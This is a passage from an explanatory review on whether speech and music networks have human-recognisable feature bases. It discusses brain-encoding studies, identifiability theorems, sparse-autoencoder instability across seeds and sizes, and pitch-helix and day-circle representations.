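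The designed features together reached a correlation of 0.079, higher than any of the speech models. Adding a speech model raised this to about 0.083, so the models contain a little information that is not in the designed features. All these correlations are low, probably in part because they are averages over 1,268 electrodes, many of which may have responded little to speech. Shimizu and colleagues also note that the data come from few people and a single podcast.

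*Signatures of the Auditory Cortex Reveal Discrepancies Across Speech Recognition Models* (2025) instead simulates earlier brain-scanning experiments on speech models and checks whether the models reproduce response patterns known from human auditory cortex. Models trained to recognise units smaller than words, such as phonemes, reproduced the patterns best. Self-supervised models and models trained on whole words did worse. The audio networks in the 2023 metamer experiments learned to recognise whole words, so they may have been less like human hearing than models trained on smaller units.

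### Why unfamiliar features can predict the brain

A model can predict brain activity even if a listener would recognise none of its features. The usual method fits a weighted sum of all of a layer's activations to the signal at each electrode, so the predictions, like a linear probe's, don't depend on the coordinates used to describe those activations. Shimizu and colleagues replaced each model's coordinates with principal components before fitting the weights.

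*Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) reports that Whisper's middle layers best predicted activity recorded from the surface of the brain. The fitted model also recovered the brain's selectivity for particular phonemes. This selectivity was found in the brain recordings and in weighted sums of Whisper's activations, so it doesn't imply that any single Whisper neuron responds to one phoneme.

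Good predictions of brain activity also don't show that a network discards the same information as the brain. In the earlier example with two frequency bands, suppose some brain cells respond only to the first band. The total across both bands would predict their activity perfectly for natural recordings, in which the bands always match, but would fail for the synthetic sound. The correlations between SAE features and EEG signals have a similar weakness.

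Feather and colleagues used 17 audio networks to predict brain scans of eight people listening to 165 everyday sounds, then checked whether the networks that predicted best also had the most recognisable metamers. The correlation was −0.06 across the whole auditory cortex. In areas selective for speech it was 0.58, but this wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

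Researchers would learn more about a network's own coordinates by comparing individual units with the brain. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) studies a network whose units have a spatial layout, somewhat like cells in the cortex. Its audio encoder developed one region that responds more to speech, another that responds more to voices, and a map of preferred frequencies like the one in human auditory cortex. A speech-selective region can still contain units that each respond to a mixture of speech sounds, so researchers would have to test those units individually, as Reid did for Whisper.

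## Must a human-aligned basis exist?

No known result guarantees that a network has a human-aligned basis. Some theorems show when a method can recover the factors behind a set of recordings, but they assume that a true set of factors exists, and those factors need not be ones people would recognise. Experiments on text models suggest that a layer often has several reasonable sets of features. Some properties, including musical pitch, may need more than one direction to represent them.

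### Why recordings alone don't reveal their factors

Suppose that a few independent factors, such as pitch and loudness, generate a set of recordings. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can identify such factors without labels unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data. Their proof constructs a rival set of factors that would produce exactly the same recordings:

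1. Convert each factor to a percentile.
2. Convert each percentile to the matching position on a standard bell curve. Because the factors are independent, the points now form a round cloud.
3. Rotate the cloud so that every factor mixes with every other. A round cloud looks the same afterwards.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first, which returns the values to their original scales.

The table applies this to three sounds, using the same 45-degree mixture as the earlier two-number example. All values are percentiles.

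| Sound | Pitch | Loudness | Rival factor 1 | Rival factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 50 | 76 | 76 |
| B | 84 | 16 | 50 | 92 |
| C | 50 | 84 | 76 | 24 |

Sounds A and B differ only in loudness, but they differ in both rival factors. Across the whole collection, the rival factors are independent of each other and have the same spread as the originals. A generator could convert the rival factors back to pitch and loudness before making each sound and produce the same output, so we can't tell from the recordings which set is the real one.

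The theorem covers any process that might turn factors into data. If the data were only weighted sums of the factors, a classical method called independent component analysis could recover the factors, provided they were independent and their distributions weren't bell-shaped. A sparse autoencoder also works with weighted sums, so the theorem doesn't rule out that it could find the directions a network uses. But those directions don't have to match the factors that produced the sound.

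Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to separate factors. The random seed and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method did. The researchers found no reliable way to tell without labels which models had separated the factors well.

### Sparsity, time and paired examples

Real data may have structure that rules out the rival factors. The assumption behind SAEs is sparsity, and *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, gives a condition under which a sparse description is unique:

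spark > 2k

Here k is the number of directions active at once, and the spark is the size of the smallest set of directions in which one is a weighted sum of the others. If two different descriptions gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave such a set with at most 2k directions, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k.

In the earlier example of a bark, a bell and a cough in two dimensions, any two directions are independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3 and k can only be 1. Uniqueness fails with two sounds at once, because a bark plus a bell gives the same vector, (0.5, 0.87), as a cough with a strength of −1.

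In a layer with 768 numbers, a dictionary's spark is at most 769, so the condition allows at most 384 active directions. A typical speech SAE uses only 50, but a real dictionary may have a much lower spark, which would lower the limit. Learning the dictionary also requires recordings with sufficiently varied combinations of features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable under a similar limit on how many occur together, even when there are more features than dimensions.

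It is less clear whether these theorems apply to actual SAEs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet the conditions, and suggests that their encoders are too simple to find the right sparse descriptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover the true features, but the proof covers only the limit where more than one feature is almost never active at once. Such sparsity is implausible for sound, though less so if the network stores narrow properties, such as one vowel, rather than broad ones like pitch.

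The way factors change over time can also help identify their axes. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) assumes that most factors barely change from one moment to the next while a few change a lot, as its measurements of natural scenes suggest. If each step in a recording changes either pitch or loudness, never both, the plotted values could still form a round cloud, but the changes between them would form a cross along the pitch and loudness axes.

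This assumption suits some properties of sound better than others. The speaker, instrument and room usually stay the same while phonemes or notes change, so time should help separate the two groups. It would help less in separating pitch from loudness in speech, because people often raise both when they stress a syllable.

Paired examples help more directly. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses pairs that share some factors, but which factors and how many are unknown. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) develops a theory of when matched pairs and other weak forms of labelling guarantee that factors can be separated.

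Such pairs are easy to make for sound, because software can change a recording's volume, echo or pitch and leave most of the rest alone. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* used pitch-shifted copies to find its chord rings, although its training encourages the features to line up without guaranteeing it. Having such pairs is probably the most realistic of the three assumptions for audio. But people must choose in advance what to change between the copies, which is partly why the method tends to find human concepts.

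### Different seeds find different features

If a layer had one correct set of features, SAEs trained from different random starting weights should all find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on text models. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same text in the same order for both, so only the starting weights differed.

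An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximise the average similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder directions. Only 42% of features were shared by this standard, and the figure was 30% for a larger SAE with 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B.

More training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than top-k SAEs. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

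Features that appear in only one of two SAEs can still have names that predict when they activate. One such feature activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its name scored 0.865 in a test where guessing would score 0.5. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and activated on something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

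Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a more hopeful interpretation. They trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features appeared in either nearly every SAE or almost none.

Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Substrings were mentioned in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

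Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different SAEs span similar subspaces. In the pitch and loudness example, this would mean that the SAEs find the same plane but use different axes within it. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because the subspaces have an effective size of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and any two subspaces that large must overlap considerably. Still, the results suggest that counting mismatched features exaggerates how much the SAEs differ in what they identify as important to the model.

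### Larger dictionaries split and combine features

The size of an SAE also affects what it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features.

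One study tested the completeness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, which shows that it had missed something. For example, the SAE with 768 features had nothing similar to the feature for the phrase "make sure" in the SAE with 1,536.

Larger SAEs also combine simpler features, as in the earlier example of a feature for sounds that are both high-pitched and loud. With three colours and three shapes, a larger SAE might replace the six separate features for colour and shape with nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square needs only one active feature.

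Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions the first had learned. It represented each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people, German and astronomy, as well as words beginning with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini chose the right feature from five options 73% of the time when given only descriptions of that feature's parts.

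The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" is not just the sum of its parts. Still, the experiment makes it hard to treat any one dictionary size as correct. A speech SAE could equally well have one feature for a man saying "m", or separate features for men's voices and "m". People would understand either version, so a layer may have several human-readable descriptions and no single correct one.

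### Pitch as a helix

Some properties have a structure that no single direction can capture. Musical pitch rises from low to high, but notes an octave apart also sound alike, which is why they share a name. Psychologists often represent both facts with a helix, a spiral that makes one turn per octave. With a radius of 1 and a rise of 0.1 per semitone, the position of note p is:

(cos(2πp/12), sin(2πp/12), 0.1p)

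The table compares distances along the vertical axis with distances between points on the helix.

| Interval | Distance in height only | Distance on the helix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 semitone | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 6 semitones (half an octave) | 0.6 | 2.09 |
| 12 semitones (an octave) | 1.2 | 1.20 |

On the helix, a note is closer to its octave than to the note halfway between them, although the octave is twice as far away along the vertical axis. A linear probe for pitch can succeed by finding the vertical axis without detecting the circle.

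Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, looked for this shape in the music generators Jukebox and MusicGen. They played each model 36 notes covering three octaves on 92 synthesised instruments, averaged the activations for each note, and fitted a helix to combinations of three principal components. The table gives the best score across layers for Jukebox, with higher scores meaning a closer fit.

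| Sound | Helix score |
|---|---|
| Hammond organ | 9.41 |
| Artificial tone with components one octave apart | 7.74 |
| Average of all instruments | 2.28 |
| Ocarina | 0.81 |
| Pure tone | 0.62 |
| Random points | 0.37 |

The researchers conclude that both models represent pitch as a helix, because every instrument's notes fit a helix better than random points did. That test is too easy, since notes arranged in order along any smooth curve could also fit better than random points. Even the pure tone passes, although the paper says that sounds without harmonics don't form a helix. The best fits are more convincing, and the organ's helix does make one turn per octave, but the clean electric guitar's makes two.

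The helix may also come largely from the sound itself. The artificial tone in the table has components at half, one, two, four and eight times its basic frequency, so it shares four of its five components with the same tone an octave higher. *Learning the helix topology of musical pitch* (2019) found a helix in the frequency content of music without using labels. *Helicality* (Sridhar and Lostanlen, 2020) found that isolated notes fit a helix best, followed by speech and then drum hits.

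The training task also affects which features a network represents. *Musical Training, but not Mere Exposure to Music* (Grasse and Tata, 2026) compared the distances between notes in several networks' representations with those expected from pitch height and from octave similarity. wav2vec 2.0, data2vec, Whisper, the music model MERT and a sound classifier all represented pitch height, but none represented notes an octave apart as similar. Further self-supervised training of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec on speech and 460 hours of music didn't change this. Octave similarity appeared when these two models were trained to transcribe piano music, but not when they were trained to transcribe speech.

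These results seem to conflict with those from Jukebox and MusicGen, neither of which learned to transcribe notes. However, the studies used different tests as well as different models. Grasse and Tata compared all the distances in a representation, which could miss a small circular component, while Yagi and colleagues searched for the three components that best fitted a helix. Running both tests on the same models would show which difference matters.

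People don't all hear octaves the same way. Grasse and Tata describe a study in which American listeners tended to sing melodies back in a different octave but with the same note names, while members of an Amazonian group did not. A basis that aligns with one group's hearing may therefore fit another's less well.

### Circles for days and months

Language models provide clearer evidence that some features need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multidimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two independent parts, or into two parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be separate features if they vary independently, but points on a circle can't be split this way because one coordinate limits what the other can be.

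"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped SAE features with similar directions and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around one circle and the months around another. A standard SAE would describe such a circle with several overlapping features, none of which shows the order of the days.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then moved the model's position on the circle from one day to another and replaced everything else in the layer with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer with activations from a problem about the other day.

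Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found little support for this. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated descriptions such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts.

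Steering Llama around the circle barely changed the hour it predicted, while steering it outside the circle changed the hour by one or two. When the researchers moved an early layer's activations around the circle in equal steps, the model's behaviour stayed nearly constant near each day and changed quickly in between. In ordinary text, activations clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty. Llama therefore seems to have seven separate states arranged in a circle.

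The same doubt applies to the pitch helix. Yagi and colleagues tested only notes a semitone apart, so the space between them may or may not represent the pitches a singer slides through from one note to the next. But even when points on a circle are separate, no single direction expresses the relations among them, and the same is true of the twelve-feature chord rings. A realistic human-aligned basis would probably need small groups of directions as well as single ones.

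### Protein features without a label

Proteins are a useful comparison because biologists have annotated many of them, but far from completely. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model that learned from protein sequences. Some features matched known annotations. Others seemed coherent but matched none, and the researchers used a language model to suggest what these features might mean.

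A feature that matches no known label may reflect a gap in human knowledge. Simon and Zou report that features can help fill in missing database entries and that some may correspond to new protein motifs (recurring patterns in the sequence). Such a feature may also be an accident of training, as can happen in audio, but biologists can often check a proposed motif against a protein's structure or function.

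### Do capable models converge?

One reason to expect a shared basis is that different models might learn the same things. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as models improve, their representations converge on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they learn from different kinds of data. They tested this by checking whether two models place the same items close together. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what models converge to.

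Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that wider or deeper networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. They corrected for this by measuring how high the scores would be if the items were matched at random. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared from global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of items. The models' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were. For example, two audio models might both place a cough nearest to a bark, while one puts them almost together and the other puts them nearly as far apart as a cough and a violin.

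This correction is disputed. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the highest score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting this maximum can remove a real trend, so they consider global convergence an open question.

Some similarity may also come from the architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 on a common global measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. As with naming scores for SAE features, high similarity doesn't necessarily reflect anything the models have learned.

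*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that nobody can judge the hypothesis without specifying which differences between representations to ignore. If any linear map is allowed, agreement can be trivial. For example, with 500 clips and 768 numbers per clip, a linear map can usually turn one model's vectors into another's exactly, whatever the models have learned. But if distances must match exactly, models of different designs will almost never agree.

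Neighbours and distances stay the same when a layer's coordinates rotate, so even if models agreed on them completely, that would not pick out any particular axes as a human-aligned basis or show that people share the structure. The evidence from audio is also less encouraging than the hypothesis suggests, since many metamers of one word recogniser are unrecognisable to other recognisers as well as to people.

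### Does alignment have to come from people?

Locatello and colleagues instead conclude from their theorem that researchers should state openly what supervision or built-in assumptions their methods rely on. In the octave experiments, octave similarity appeared only after the networks learned to transcribe notes, which supports the idea that the training task can teach a network a human concept.

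The assumptions needed to learn human-recognisable features may be weak and true of most natural data. Sparsity and gradual change, for example, can be defined without pitch, phonemes or any other human concept, and MuQ formed chord rings without chord labels. However, the researchers needed pitch-shifted copies of the audio to find those rings. It seems likely that networks can learn some human-like structure by themselves, but that people have to supply some of the assumptions needed to find it.

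Supervision also has a cost, because it can align a representation only with the concepts that someone thought to include.

### Could people learn a network's concepts?

People might be able to learn features they don't recognise at first. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which learned from self-play, without human games. After seeing positions that illustrated these concepts, all four leading grandmasters in the study improved at solving similar ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing new words for concepts that people and machines don't yet share.

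If this works widely, a basis could become human-aligned because people learn to recognise its features. Hearing may be trainable in a similar way. Grasse and Tata cite an early study in which musicians rated notes an octave apart as more alike than non-musicians did, although a later study found no significant link with musical ability.

The chess result is encouraging, but it comes from four elite players in a game where a strong program can check whether a move is good. Someone learning an unfamiliar audio feature would have no such check, only examples of when the feature is active. The chess players might also have learned a simpler rule that gives the same moves, so solving more positions doesn't prove that they acquired the same concept as AlphaZero.

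### Features with no short description

Some features may also have no compact human description. A network could benefit from a direction that responds to an irregular collection of sounds that happen to require the same prediction. People could memorise the collection but couldn't tell whether a new sound belonged to it. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, though they don't go this far.

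The seed and size experiments are compatible with this view but don't establish it. Many of the features that vary between SAEs have clear descriptions, and in GPT-2 the stable features matter more to the model than the unstable ones. AlphaZero's chess concepts also show that a concept can be learnable even if it is unfamiliar to experts.

Some important features may have no human description, but this is hard to test, because a feature that listeners can't describe might only need a better choice of directions, a different dictionary size or more patient listeners. Showing that every important feature has a human description is just as hard. Automatic naming already fails for most features in the strictest audio test, and the recovery theorems don't guarantee that the recovered factors will be easy to describe.
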